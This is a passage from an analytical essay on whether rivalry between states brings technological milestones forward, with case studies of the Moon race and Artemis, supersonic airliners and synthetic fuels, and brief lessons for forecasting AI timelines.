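Haste also killed three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The capsule was filled with pure oxygen, and they could not open the hatch quickly. NASA spent the next 21 months redesigning the spacecraft before flying a crew in it.

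### The Soviet side

The Soviet Union ran its Moon effort through competing design bureaus, each with its own patrons. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and Gagarin. Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer who employed Nikita Khrushchev's son, also wanted to run Moon missions. In 1964 the Soviet leadership assigned Korolev the landing and Chelomei a flight around the Moon, with separate rockets and spacecraft. Khrushchev lost power two months later, and his successors reorganized the work.

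The Soviet programme had much less money than Apollo and spread it over more projects. Its best engine designer, Valentin Glushko, also stopped working with Korolev on the Moon rocket. Glushko wanted to burn toxic propellants that can sit in a rocket for months, and Korolev refused to put a crew on top of them. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov could not produce a very large rocket engine in time, so the first stage of the rocket, the N1, used thirty smaller engines, compared with five on the Saturn V.

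Korolev died in January 1966. His successor, Vasily Mishin, tested all the N1's stages together from the first launch, as Mueller had done with the Saturn V. But the Soviet Union had not built a stand to fire the whole first stage. The engineers could not test every engine either, because engines could not be reused after firing, so they fired a sample from each batch and installed the rest.

All four launches of the Soviet N1 moon rocket failed while the first stage was still burning. In February 1969 a fire in the engine bay led the control system to shut down all the engines. On 3 July, less than three weeks before the American landing, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The launches of 1971 and 1972 also ended in explosions. Soviet leaders halted the programme in 1974, with two more rockets nearly ready, and officials denied until 1989 that they had been trying to land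 anyone on the Moon.

The same testing method gave opposite results in the two countries, and the ground tests explain much of the difference. A rival that matches the leader's pace without the leader's money may not save any time.

### The stall

The decisions that ended Apollo came before anyone had landed on the Moon. In 1967 Congress made deep cuts to the programme NASA had planned to follow the first landings, which included longer stays on the surface. In August 1968 Webb stopped production of the Saturn V at fifteen rockets. NASA and its contractors had employed about 400,000 people at the peak, and nearly half had left the work by July 1969.

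Thomas Paine, who followed Webb, hoped that the landing would revive support. In September 1969 a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, a base on the Moon and a crewed flight to Mars, which could leave in the 1980s if Congress funded it. President Nixon answered in March 1970 that space spending had to fit within "a rigorous system of national priorities". By then NASA had cancelled Apollo 20 to free its rocket for Skylab, a small space station. In September 1970 the agency cancelled two more landings, so Apollo 18, 19 and 20 never flew. The savings were small because the rockets, two of which are now in museums, already existed.

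The Shuttle was the only project on Agnew's list that survived. Nixon approved it in January 1972, after his budget office had limited development spending to about half of what a fully reusable design needed. NASA settled for a reusable orbiter with solid-fuel boosters and a disposable fuel tank. The agency had forecast close to 50 flights a year, but the most it achieved was nine, in 1985. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, and fourteen astronauts died in two accidents. It could not leave low Earth orbit, unlike the Moon rocket it replaced.

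Prestige still had some influence. When the budget office considered dropping Apollo 16 and 17 as well, its deputy director, Caspar Weinberger, warned Nixon in 1971 that doing so would suggest America's best years were behind it, and Nixon agreed. Rivalry was still strong enough to save two flights that NASA had mostly paid for, but not to start a new programme.

### Did Apollo cause the stall?

The historian John Logsdon concluded in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010) that Apollo was a dead end for human travel beyond the Earth's neighbourhood, and that its effect on the later American space programme was on balance negative. There is a good case for this. Before 1961 von Braun and others had expected to build a reusable shuttle, then a station, and to go to the Moon from there. Apollo skipped the first two steps, and left NASA with equipment too expensive for an ordinary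 budget and an organisation built around a single goal it had already reached.

The opposing view is that Apollo was an exception and the stall after it was normal. NASA's share of federal spending was almost the same in 1975 as in 1961. George H. W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon in 1989, without a race, and Congress balked at a cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. George W. Bush proposed another in 2004, with a landing by 2020, and Barack Obama cancelled it in 2010. On this view, Apollo did not cut short a steady programme, because nobody would have funded one.

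If Apollo caused the stall, countries that took a more gradual route should have got further. The Soviet Union moved on to space stations, launching the first in 1971 and keeping crews aboard Mir for most of the period from 1986 to 1999, but its cosmonauts never left low Earth orbit. This evidence is imperfect, because the Soviet programme had also been through the race and lost. China is a better test. It sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, built a station, and plans a Moon landing by 2030. That would be 27 years after its first crewed flight, compared with eight for the United States, even though China has known from the start that a landing is possible. The gradual route to the Moon seems slow, and it may not succeed.

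Both arguments are partly right. A lack of money, rather than Apollo, explains why nobody went back to the Moon. But Apollo helps explain why NASA could not send crews farther with the money it still had, since the agency had no reusable rocket and no experience of refuelling in space. Apollo also provided an early market for integrated circuits, and the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley have since measured the race's effects on American manufacturing, but none of this kept people travelling to the Moon.

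Rivalry probably brought the first Moon landing forward by decades, and at least by years. There is no evidence yet that it has sped up regular travel, and it may have delayed it. A race can bring a milestone forward and leave a gap after it, but the gap doesn't prove that the world would have done better without the race.

### What changed while nobody was racing

The largest fall in the cost of reaching orbit came during the lull. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA needed another way to supply the International Space Station and offered companies fixed-price contracts to carry cargo. One of them, SpaceX, landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026) shows in its list of recent news that, by 30 May 2026, the company had launched 50 missions that year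 for its Starlink internet satellites alone, or one every three days. A government customer mattered a great deal here, as it had for jet airliners, but NASA did not offer the contracts to beat a rival state.

Congress meanwhile had NASA build the Space Launch System (SLS), a single-use rocket made largely from Shuttle parts. Artemis, the American programme to return to the Moon, uses this rocket. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the Orion crew capsule and ground systems.

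Artemis II, the first crewed flight of that rocket, left Florida on 1 April 2026 and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April, according to NASA (2026). Its four astronauts flew around the Moon without landing, passing 4,067 miles above the surface. At their farthest they were 252,756 miles from Earth, breaking the record Apollo 13 set in 1970. The flight ended the stall in one sense, since people can again travel as far as the Moon. Apollo 8 did roughly the same in 1968, though it also went into lunar orbit.

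### New dates or only new speeches?

American officials now describe the return to the Moon as a race with China. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, delivered at the Kennedy Space Center, Isaacman (2026) spoke of "a new space race" and blamed institutional inertia for letting China come so close. He holds up Apollo's pace as the standard, with nine months between the end of Apollo 7 and the landing of Apollo 11. His own target is slower. Byrne (2026) reported for NPR that Isaacman wants an Artemis launch every ten months, while Apollo launches came five months apart on average.

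Seven years of talk about a race have not brought NASA's planned Moon landing forward. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that the United States was in a space race again and told NASA to land astronauts by 2024, four years ahead of its plan for 2028. As Smith (2026) recounts in *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon*, that deadline slipped repeatedly, and the target is 2028 again.

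Isaacman's reorganisation in February 2026 turned Artemis III from the first landing into a test flight near Earth, in which Orion will dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Artemis IV is now the first landing, in early 2028. NASA moved the next landing, Artemis V, from 2030 to late 2028, according to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig*. It is the only landing whose official date has moved earlier, and that date depends on everything before it going to schedule. By the spring, the docking flight had slipped to late 2027, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026). In October NASA was aiming for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026).

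The landers are the main reason for doubt. *SpaceX Starship timeline delays astronaut moon landing for NASA's Artemis 3 mission* describes an internal schedule, obtained by Politico, in which SpaceX would move fuel between two ships in orbit in June 2026, land without a crew in June 2027, and attempt a crewed landing in September 2028 at the earliest. The schedule that NASA's lander manager set out in *NASA’S Human Landing System* (Creech) starts in the last quarter of 2026 and still includes the fuel transfer as a future step. SpaceX and Blue Origin must also each land without a crew first. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its pad in the spring, and the first flight of its small cargo lander has slipped from 2026 to early 2027. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA will choose between the two landers only when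 tests show which is readier. A landing in early 2028 looks unlikely, and one by the end of that year would need almost everything to work the first time.

China's plan has changed less. Its officials have said since 2023 that they aim to land astronauts before 2030. Wang Xiang, the chief designer of the lunar programme, described the method at a symposium in Beijing on 31 October 2026. Two Long March 10 rockets will separately launch a lander, Lanyue, and a crew ship, Mengzhou, which will meet in lunar orbit before two of the three crew members land. This is Houbolt's lunar-orbit rendezvous with two launches instead of one. According to Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026), Wang said this approach suits the technology and launch sites China already has.

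Smith describes a slide from Wang's talk that lists three uncrewed tests: a Mengzhou flight in Earth orbit in 2027, a Lanyue landing test in 2028 and a full rehearsal in 2029. That schedule leaves little room for a crewed landing in 2029, so the target is more likely 2030 than 2029. Fan and Li (2026) report in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* that engineers tested a prototype of the rocket and the capsule's escape system in February 2026, and that a related rocket, the Long March 10B, reached orbit on its first flight in July. There is no sign that China brought its date forward in response to Artemis, or relaxed it when Artemis slipped.

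In July, Isaacman compared his target of the end of 2028 with China's promise of "before 2030" and said the gap was a matter of months, according to IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026). Another one-year delay on the American side would close that gap.

Robotic missions have also fallen behind announced plans. NASA had expected up to four private cargo landers to fly in 2026, but none had launched by late October (Foust, 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). In August, China called off the launch of its Chang'e-7 lander hours before lift-off and postponed it until at least 2027. NASA announced in March that it planned nine robotic landings for 2027 and ten for 2028, but by October a senior official was mentioning only the 2028 figure.

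The best evidence that the contest does matter comes from Isaacman. "The latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China," he told a conference in September, adding that little of the past year's progress would have happened without the competition. He is well placed to know what Congress will tolerate, though he also benefits if people believe it. Rivalry gave him room to cancel projects. Contracts for Artemis hardware that NASA has since dropped had reached $5.9 billion, according to an audit reported in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026). Ending such projects may save time later. But the rocket and capsule that flew in April came from programmes that began in 2011 and 2006, before anyone in Washington was seriously worried about a Chinese landing.

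NASA now receives less than half a percent of federal spending, about a tenth of its share in 1966. Kennedy's race with the Soviet Union raised NASA's budget within a year and then brought the landing date forward. The present race has so far changed only how the programme is organised and the planned date of a second landing. Until an Artemis landing happens earlier than the pre-2019 plan called for, forecasters should count the time gained as zero.

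| | First crewed Moon landing | Return to the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | July 1969 | Not yet reached; American target 2028, Chinese target by 2030 |
| Date without rivalry | About 1975 to after 2030 | About 2028 on NASA's plan before March 2019, which had already slipped by other standards |
| Change in spending | From 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966 | Still below 0.5% |
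| When rivalry eased | Spending fell from 1967, landings stopped in 1972, and no crew left low Earth orbit until 2026 | Rivalry has not eased |

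## Will anyone pay for the result? Supersonic airliners

Apollo needed only one customer, the government that ordered it, but an airliner has to sell to airlines, which have to fill its seats. In the 1960s Britain and France jointly competed with the Soviet Union and the United States to build an airliner that could fly faster than sound. The contest has two milestones: the first flight of a supersonic airliner, and a service that covers its costs without state support.

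British engineers began studying supersonic airliners in 1954. By 1962 Sud Aviation in France had a similar design, and both governments feared that American firms, which already dominated the market for jet airliners, would take the supersonic market too. Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde. On 4 June 1963 the American airline Pan Am announced that it had taken options on Concorde, and the next day President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic transport (SST) of its own, with the government paying three quarters of the development cost. The Soviet government ordered the Tupolev Tu-144 that July.

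| | Concorde | Tu-144 | American SST (Boeing 2707) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | November 1962 | July 1963 | June 1963 |
| First flight | 2 March 1969 | 31 December 1968 | Never |
| Passenger service | January 1976 to October 2003 | November 1977 to June 1978 | Never |
| Aircraft built | 20, of which airlines flew 14 | 16 | None finished |
| Passengers | About 2.5 million on British Airways alone | About 3,200 | None |

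### Why speed cost so much

The distance a jet can fly depends on how much of its weight is fuel and how well it uses that fuel:

R = (h/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)

R is the range, η is the engines' efficiency, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the aircraft's mass at the start and end of the flight. The term h/g is the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by gravitational acceleration, about 4,400 kilometres.

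Supersonic flight lowers L/D because the aircraft compresses the air into shock waves, which carry away energy that the engines have to replace. Concorde's L/D at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, was a little over 7, compared with about 17 for a large jet flying just below Mach 1. Its engines made up some of the difference by turning about 40% of the fuel's energy into useful work, against perhaps 30% for the early Boeing 747. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.9 for Concorde and 5.1 for the 747. With the same share of its weight in fuel, Concorde could therefore fly less than 60% as far.

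Fuel had to make up more than half of Concorde's take-off weight for it to cross the Atlantic. Of the maximum 185 tonnes, the aircraft itself accounted for about 79 and a full load of fuel for 96, which left around 10 for a hundred passengers and their bags. A 747 carried about four times as many people over the same route on a similar amount of fuel.

These margins also left very little room for extra weight. If Concorde's structure had come out an eighth heavier than planned, the excess would have weighed as much as all its passengers. Boeing took a bigger risk with the design that beat Lockheed to the American contract at the end of 1966, which was meant to carry 250 to 300 passengers at Mach 2.7. Air that comes to rest against an aircraft's nose heats up to T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M the Mach number. At cruising height that is about 120°C at Mach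 2 and 260°C at Mach 2.7. Ordinary aluminium alloys cannot withstand the higher temperature, so Boeing had to use titanium. It also planned wings that would swing forward for landing and back for high-speed flight. The pivots and the structure around them weighed so much that the aircraft could not have carried a useful load across the Atlantic, and in 1968 Boeing abandoned them and started a new design with a fixed wing.

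Aircraft designers could not eliminate the noise. The shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, over a strip about 80 kilometres wide. For six months in 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets fly over Oklahoma City to see whether residents would get used to the booms. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) puts the total at 1,253. By the end, about a quarter of the people surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

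### Why Congress stopped and Europe went on

The decisive vote on the American programme came in March 1971, when both rival aircraft were already flying. Supporters argued that airlines would buy Concordes if they could not buy Boeings, which would cost the country jobs, export earnings and its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the sonic boom, noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. They also asked why taxpayers should finance faster travel for wealthy passengers, and argued that private lenders should have been willing to fund the aircraft if it was a good investment. Economists who agreed on little else, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, opposed the subsidy.

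The government expected to recover its money once Boeing had sold about 300 aircraft, and official forecasts put sales at about 500. Those forecasts depended heavily on whether airlines could fly supersonically over land. The House voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate by 51 to 46. By then the government had spent close to $1 billion.

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll compared the SST with five other federal attempts to develop commercial technology in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They judged only one of the six, NASA's work on communications satellites, to have been clearly worth its cost. They argue that contracts spread money across congressional districts before anyone knows whether the product will sell, and that members from those districts keep defending the project after the evidence turns against it. The SST survived doubtful economic studies for years and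 lost its funding only after noise and pollution had made it a national issue. So the vote was not only a judgment about the market, although the market gave members little reason to save the aircraft.

Britain had tried to leave Concorde much earlier. Harold Wilson's government wanted to cancel it in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would sue for a large part of the cost. Later governments also had jobs to protect and wanted French consent to join the European Economic Community. Development was originally estimated at £150–170 million but had cost more than £1.1 billion by 1976, although inflation explains part of the rise. Biologists now use the term "Concorde fallacy" for continuing to invest in something because of what has already been spent on it.

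The treaty between Britain and France kept Concorde going more reliably than fear of a competitor sustained the American project. Forecasters should consider how hard a national project would be to cancel, as well as how much its sponsors fear a competitor.

### What the airlines did

When Concorde first flew, 16 airlines held options on 74 aircraft. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, and the oil price quadrupled within a year. Only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, bought the aircraft. They first flew it from Paris to Rio de Janeiro and from London to Bahrain, then added Washington in May 1976. New York's port authority objected to the take-off noise and kept Concorde out until November 1977. The airlines tried several other routes, including one to Singapore, but only the North Atlantic market lasted. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde from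 the 1980s, but it never had to repay the cost of developing the aircraft.

The Soviet service was far smaller. The Tu-144 could cruise at Mach 2 only by burning extra fuel in its engines' exhaust, which shortened its range. One broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people. Aeroflot, the state airline, carried passengers on a single route, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, for seven months. It made 55 of these flights, averaging fewer than 60 passengers each, and ended the service after an improved version crashed on a test flight.

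Rivalry did produce two supersonic airliners by early 1969, with the Soviet one flying two months before Concorde. It is hard to say how much time rivalry gained. Britain was interested before any rival had committed itself, so a slower European project might have flown in the mid-1970s without a race. If governments had left the matter to companies, there might still be no supersonic airliner. Rivalry therefore brought the first flight forward by anywhere from about six years to more than sixty. It did not bring forward a service that pays for itself, because nobody has achieved one.

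Ruttan recounts how military orders for jet tankers helped Boeing build the 707. Airlines then bought it in large numbers because it was fast and cheap to run, so state money had sped up the arrival of a plane they wanted. State money also paid for Concorde, which airlines did not want at its price. AI looks more like the 707, since companies and individuals already pay to use it. That makes a long stall after the first demonstration less likely, unless the system is so expensive that no customer would pay for it.

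### Did the bans kill the market?

Defenders of supersonic travel argue that regulation, rather than weak passenger demand, may explain the small number of sales. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, which ruled out New York to Los Angeles and every other inland route, and several other countries had similar rules. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options before the ban took effect, but this does not refute the argument, because the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970 and airlines could see it coming.

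Other evidence counts against the reply. The ban did not affect flights from London to New York, one of the richest long-distance routes in the world, yet that route kept only a handful of Concordes busy. The Soviet Union let the Tu-144 fly supersonically over land and the service still failed, but the aircraft was so unreliable that this is weak evidence. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, so the ban would not have applied. Airlines preferred lower running costs, and Boeing built the slower, more efficient 787 instead.

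A better test began in 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days (*Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, Federal Register). He complained that the old rules were "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries", though no other country was flying even a prototype supersonic airliner. The order provided no new money and did not promise any purchases.

The FAA missed that deadline by almost seven months and proposed a replacement at the end of June 2026. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would allow an aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom added no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom added about 2 pounds per square foot. AIN (2026) reports that the first operators would rely on "Mach cutoff", which means flying at a height and speed where the boom bends back upwards before it reaches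 the ground, because sound travels faster in the warm air below. This works only at speeds slightly above Mach 1. At Mach 1.2, a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States would take about an hour and a quarter less than at Mach 0.85, ignoring the climb and descent. The FAA still has to set separate limits for take-off and landing, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027.

NASA's X-59 may eventually allow faster flight. Its long, thin shape should keep the shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a thump instead of a bang. NASA had planned to fly it in 2021, but it first flew on 28 October 2025. Within a year of that flight, it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). NASA took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, in November (Ryan, *NASA Takes Ownership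 of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, 2026). The team must measure its noise before NASA can fly it over towns and ask residents what they think. The X-59 carries one pilot and no passengers, so it can help answer the objection about noise but not the one about cost.

The company closest to producing a supersonic airliner is Boom Supersonic of Colorado, which flew a small test aircraft past Mach 1 in January 2025. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry passengers at Mach 1.7 over water. Converge Digest puts Boom's order book at 130 aircraft, for customers including United, American and Japan Airlines. That is more than Concorde ever had on paper, but Concorde's record shows that such commitments may not become sales. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that Boom would not meet its 2029 target (Slashdot, *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data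 Centers*, 2026).

Boom is meanwhile adapting its engine into a gas turbine that generates electricity for data centres, with orders worth more than $1.25 billion and first deliveries due in mid-2027. In November 2026, engineers first ran the core that the turbine and the airliner's engine will share (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, said in a Boom Supersonic announcement that a $300 million investment and the first turbine order had given the company enough money to finish the airliner as well. If he is right, Boom's data-centre business will have paid for an airliner that airlines would not fund.

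The test is incomplete because the ban is still in force and no new supersonic airliner is ready to fly if it is lifted. Lifting it would open more routes, and a quiet aircraft might win some customers that Concorde could not. But 18 months after the order, no airline or government has committed the money to build one. The bans probably shrank an already small market, and fuel and development costs would have kept it small without them.

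| | First supersonic airliner flight | Service that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | December 1968 | Not yet reached |
| Date without rivalry | Mid-1970s to after 2030 | Unknown; no sign that rivalry brought it closer |
| Change in spending | From small design studies to more than £1.1 billion on Concorde by 1976 and about $1 billion on the American SST by 1971 | Private money since the 2000s; no large state programme |
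| When rivalry eased | The United States withdrew in 1971; Britain and France finished Concorde but ended production in 1979 | Concorde retired in 2003 with no successor |

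## Does the reason for urgency last? Synthetic fuels

Synthetic fuel is petrol or diesel made from coal or shale instead of crude oil. Unlike Concorde, it has never lacked buyers, because any engine will burn it, but it usually costs more than ordinary petrol. Governments have paid the difference when they feared losing their oil supply, so a synthetic fuel programme can last only while they still have that fear.

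The first milestone is production of 100,000 barrels a day, enough to matter nationally. The second is production that pays for itself without state help.

### How coal becomes petrol

Petrol has about two hydrogen atoms for every carbon atom, while coal has fewer than one. Coal is also made of large, tangled molecules. Turning coal into a liquid means breaking up those molecules and adding hydrogen.

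The German chemist Friedrich Bergius found a way to do both at once, called direct hydrogenation. Stranges's *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* dates this work to 1910–25. Operators mix powdered coal into a slurry and pump it into a reactor with hydrogen, at 400–600°C and at least 200 times atmospheric pressure. The heat breaks the coal molecules, and hydrogen attaches to the broken ends before they can rejoin. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without being consumed. The leftover solids react with steam to make more hydrogen.

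Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented the other method in 1923. It takes the coal apart completely, using steam and oxygen to turn it into carbon monoxide and hydrogen. After cleaning, the gas passes over a catalyst at about 200°C, where the carbon atoms link into chains:

n CO + (2n+1) H<sub>2</sub> → C<sub>n</sub>H<sub>2n+2</sub> + n H<sub>2</sub>O

With n = 8 the product is octane, a component of petrol. Nearly half the hydrogen ends up in the water, which is one reason the process wastes so much of the coal's energy. Fischer–Tropsch plants make good diesel but poor petrol, whereas hydrogenation makes fuel good enough for aircraft.

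Both methods need enormous plants. *The Death of Synfuels*, by the economist Hans Landsberg in Resources, puts the cost of a plant producing 50,000 barrels a day at $3.5–4.5 billion in the 1980s. If lenders and investors wanted 15% of a $4 billion cost back each year, the plant would have to earn about $33 on every barrel before paying for coal or wages. That $33 stays the same when oil gets cheaper, so whether the plant makes money depends on the oil price.

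### Germany: war enlarges a known process

The chemical company IG Farben began making petrol from coal at Leuna in 1927, six years before Hitler took power. Imported fuel was several times cheaper. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysis and Catalysis*, the industry might have collapsed without its special relationship with the Nazi government.

According to *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978), that government protected the industry by raising the duty on imported petrol to about 30 US cents a gallon by the end of 1936 and by guaranteeing IG Farben's prices and sales for ten years in return for higher output. In 1936 Hermann Göring took charge of a plan to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within 18 months. The plan included ten new hydrogenation plants, but steel and workers ran short. Officials cut the targets by 15% in 1938, and production in 1940 was still about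 5% below the lower targets.

Even so, the programme reached a scale that nobody had approached in peacetime. When war broke out, 14 plants could make about 1.5 million tonnes a year, or roughly 33,000 barrels a day. The Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research* puts the peak, in early 1944, at more than 124,000 barrels a day from 25 plants. They supplied 92% of Germany's aviation petrol and half of all its petroleum. By September 1944 about 30% of the fuel industry's workers were slave labourers. Allied bombers began attacking the plants in May 1944, and by February 1945 output of synthetic aviation petrol was 0.5% of its level a year earlier.

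Preparation for war therefore brought forward large-scale production, but not the invention or the first plant. The reason for urgency lasted beyond construction because the government feared a blockade and was planning the war that would cause one. After 1945, West German owners converted several surviving plants to refine imported oil.

Japan had the same motive and failed. In *Synthetic Fuel Production in Prewar and World War II Japan*, Stranges credits Japanese chemists with excellent laboratory research on both processes. But engineers rushed to build large plants without a pilot stage and never got either process to work at scale. Germany, by contrast, had run the Leuna plant for nine years before Göring's expansion.

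### South Africa: an embargo that lasted

South Africa opened a Fischer–Tropsch plant in 1955, run by the state company Sasol, and greatly expanded production as sanctions against apartheid tightened (*Synthetic Production of Gasoline* (2015)). Arab exporters stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973. Iran then supplied most of the country's oil imports until the 1979 revolution, when the new Iranian government also stopped sales. Sasol's second plant, ordered in 1974, started up in 1980, and a third followed in 1982. Together they could make roughly 150,000 barrels a day.

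The oil embargo lasted until 1993, more than a decade after the most expensive part of the work, building the two plants, was finished. The government also supported Sasol's income when oil was cheap, and the plants are still running. South Africa was not a great power and was not racing anyone, but its experience shows that a lasting threat can support a technology's development, whatever the source of the threat.

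### The American programmes

The United States has abandoned synthetic fuel twice. Congress authorised the first programme in April 1944, when petrol was rationed, but its main test plant, in Missouri, didn't open until 1949. That August the Bureau of Mines said it could make petrol from coal for as little as 1.6 cents a gallon. By 1953 the Bureau's estimate was 19.1 cents and an oil industry council's was 34.8, while ordinary petrol cost about 10.6. American companies had meanwhile found giant oil fields in the Middle East. Congress ended the funding in 1953, after authorising a total of $87.6 million.

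The second programme followed two oil shocks. In 1973 Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States because it supported Israel, and in 1979 the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies again. By then, according to *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies*, many companies and officials had long wanted a law to commercialise synthetic fuel. The Energy Security Act of June 1980 set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation (SFC) to subsidise private plants through loan and price guarantees. Congress set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It planned to provide $88 billion, with slightly under $20 billion available immediately.

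The targets were far beyond what anyone could build. The first required ten plants of 50,000 barrels a day within seven years, when the country had none of that size. The second required forty such plants, which at Landsberg's prices would have cost about $160 billion. In February 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) said even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, then found that the SFC had signed contracts for only 9,500 barrels a day (*Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*). Companies told the auditors they had dropped projects mainly because of a world oil glut, falling prices and construction costs.

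The oil shocks had helped cause the glut. High prices led drivers and factories to use less oil and made it worthwhile to drill in places such as Alaska and the North Sea. Prices began to soften in 1982 and collapsed in 1986.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota was well managed, but its owners still gave it up. It turned coal into gas, a simpler task than making petrol, and its output was equivalent to 23,000 barrels of oil a day. Construction began in August 1981 and finished in December 1984, on time and within budget, but the fear of shortage had faded by then. In January 1982 the owners forecast a profit of $2.2 billion by 1996. By September 1983 they forecast a loss of $1.2 billion, mainly because expected energy prices had fallen (GAO's *Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985)). They abandoned the project in August 1985 and defaulted on $1.54 billion of government-guaranteed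 loans. The government ran the plant until it found a buyer in 1988.

Congress had written that the SFC would end "in no event prior to September 1992", but abolished it in December 1985, effective the following April. By then, Congress had cut the $16.5 billion the Treasury had made available to $7.9 billion, and the SFC had committed $1.7 billion to four projects.

Landsberg thought the programme should have aimed at learning and that its production targets had distorted it. Cohen, Noll and colleagues included synthetic fuel among the federal projects they judged not clearly worth their cost. They also argue that contracts in many districts kept the supersonic airliner project going for eight years. If so, the SFC may have lasted less than six years because it had few contracts.

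The United States kept funding research into direct hydrogenation on a smaller scale. NETL, the Energy Department's fossil-fuel laboratory, reviewed 25 years of this work and reported that much of the progress came after the big demonstration plants had closed by 1983. The research greatly improved the process but never led to a commercial industry.

### The price needed and the price received

One SFC project, Union Oil's plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado, illustrates the problem. The plant was meant to produce oil by heating shale, a type of rock. In 1981 the government guaranteed Union a price of $42.50 a barrel, rising with inflation, for the plant's oil. If the market price was lower, the government would pay the difference, up to a total of $400 million. The guaranteed price was slightly below the 1980 market price, so Union expected never to need the money.

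Union finished building the plant in 1983, then tried to start it more than 40 times before selling any oil in December 1986. GAO's *Parachute Creek Shale Oil Project's Economic and Operational Outlook* (1987) gives the figures for the government's first payment, which covered 12,570 barrels:

| | Per barrel |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed price | $44.93 |
| Market price | $11.13 |
| Paid by the government | $33.80 |

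The payment was about $425,000. At the plant's full output of 10,400 barrels a day, a gap that wide would have used up the $400 million in a little over three years.

The market price of $11.13 a barrel could not have covered the building costs either. By the end of 1986 Union had spent $961 million, about twice what it had budgeted in 1981. Spread over 20 years of full production, that is nearly $13 a barrel before interest, so Union would have lost money even if the mining and heating had been free. It closed the plant in 1991.

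The people running the programme overestimated future oil prices. In October 1985 the SFC assumed that oil would cost $69 a barrel in 1996, and offered Union another $500 million to modify the plant. Two commercial forecasters expected $40 and $47. The actual price in 1996 was a little over $20.

### What the case can prove about rivalry

The threat to American oil supplies came mainly from oil exporters, several of which, including Saudi Arabia, were partners of the United States. The Soviet Union played a smaller part. Its invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 raised fears for the Persian Gulf, and a month later President Carter warned that the United States would use force to stop an outside power from taking control there. But the two countries were not competing to make synthetic fuel, so the American programme is not evidence of how much time such a contest saves. The German programme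 is closer to a case of great-power rivalry, although the government was preparing for war, not racing another country to make fuel from coal.

The case is better evidence about what happens when the reason for a programme disappears. A forecaster can compare how long the work will take with how long the threat is likely to last. The threat to South Africa outlasted the work, but the threat to the United States ended first, even though the Americans had far more money. Rivalry between states usually lasts longer than a high oil price, because high prices encourage people to find more oil. But the specific fear behind a programme can end while the rivalry continues, as American fear of losing the Moon race did in 1969.

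For AI, this check matters more the later a forecaster expects AGI. It is reasonable to assume that Washington will still be worried about China in 2027 or 2028, but a forecaster who expects AGI in the 2040s should not count on today's urgency lasting, and should expect some of the funding it has prompted to end.

### China after Hormuz

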